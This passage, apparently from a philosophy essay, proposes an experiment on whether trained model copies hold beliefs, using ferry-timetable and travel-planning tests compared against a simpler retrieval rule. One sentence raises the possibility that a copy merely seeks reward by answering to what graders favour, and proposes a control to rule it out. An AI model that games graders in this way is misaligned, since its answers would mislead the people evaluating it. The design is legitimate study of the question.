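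The researchers would use some of each copy's answers to work out what it seems to believe, then predict its new bets and travel plans. They would compare these predictions with those of a simpler rule, for example that the copy repeats the document most similar to the question. Next, they would give each copy a reliable report that the last ferry leaves an hour earlier than the copy had said. If the copy has a belief about the ferry, its plans for dinner and for catching the train on the mainland should also change and stay changed. The researchers would also report conflicts that don't exist, to see whether either copy simply gives way. To rule out reward-seeking, they could repeat the tests with copies that had learned opposite things about whether graders reward consistency.

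The results could count against either view. If attributing beliefs predicted the first copy's plans much better than the simpler rule did, even though that copy ignored every conflict, interpretationists would have an example of belief without striving for coherence. If attributing beliefs had the same advantage for the second copy, while most of its answers still conflicted, they would have an example of belief without achieved coherence. Someone who ties belief to inner structure or consciousness could reject both examples.

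The training might also fail to separate the two abilities. Planning a trip requires noticing when a ferry leaves before the bus to the harbour arrives, so a copy that ignored every conflict might be unable to plan at all. The second copy might correct its picture of the island so quickly that the picture soon became coherent. In that case, a model would need both abilities to use what it knows, and the two views would differ on very few systems that anyone could build.
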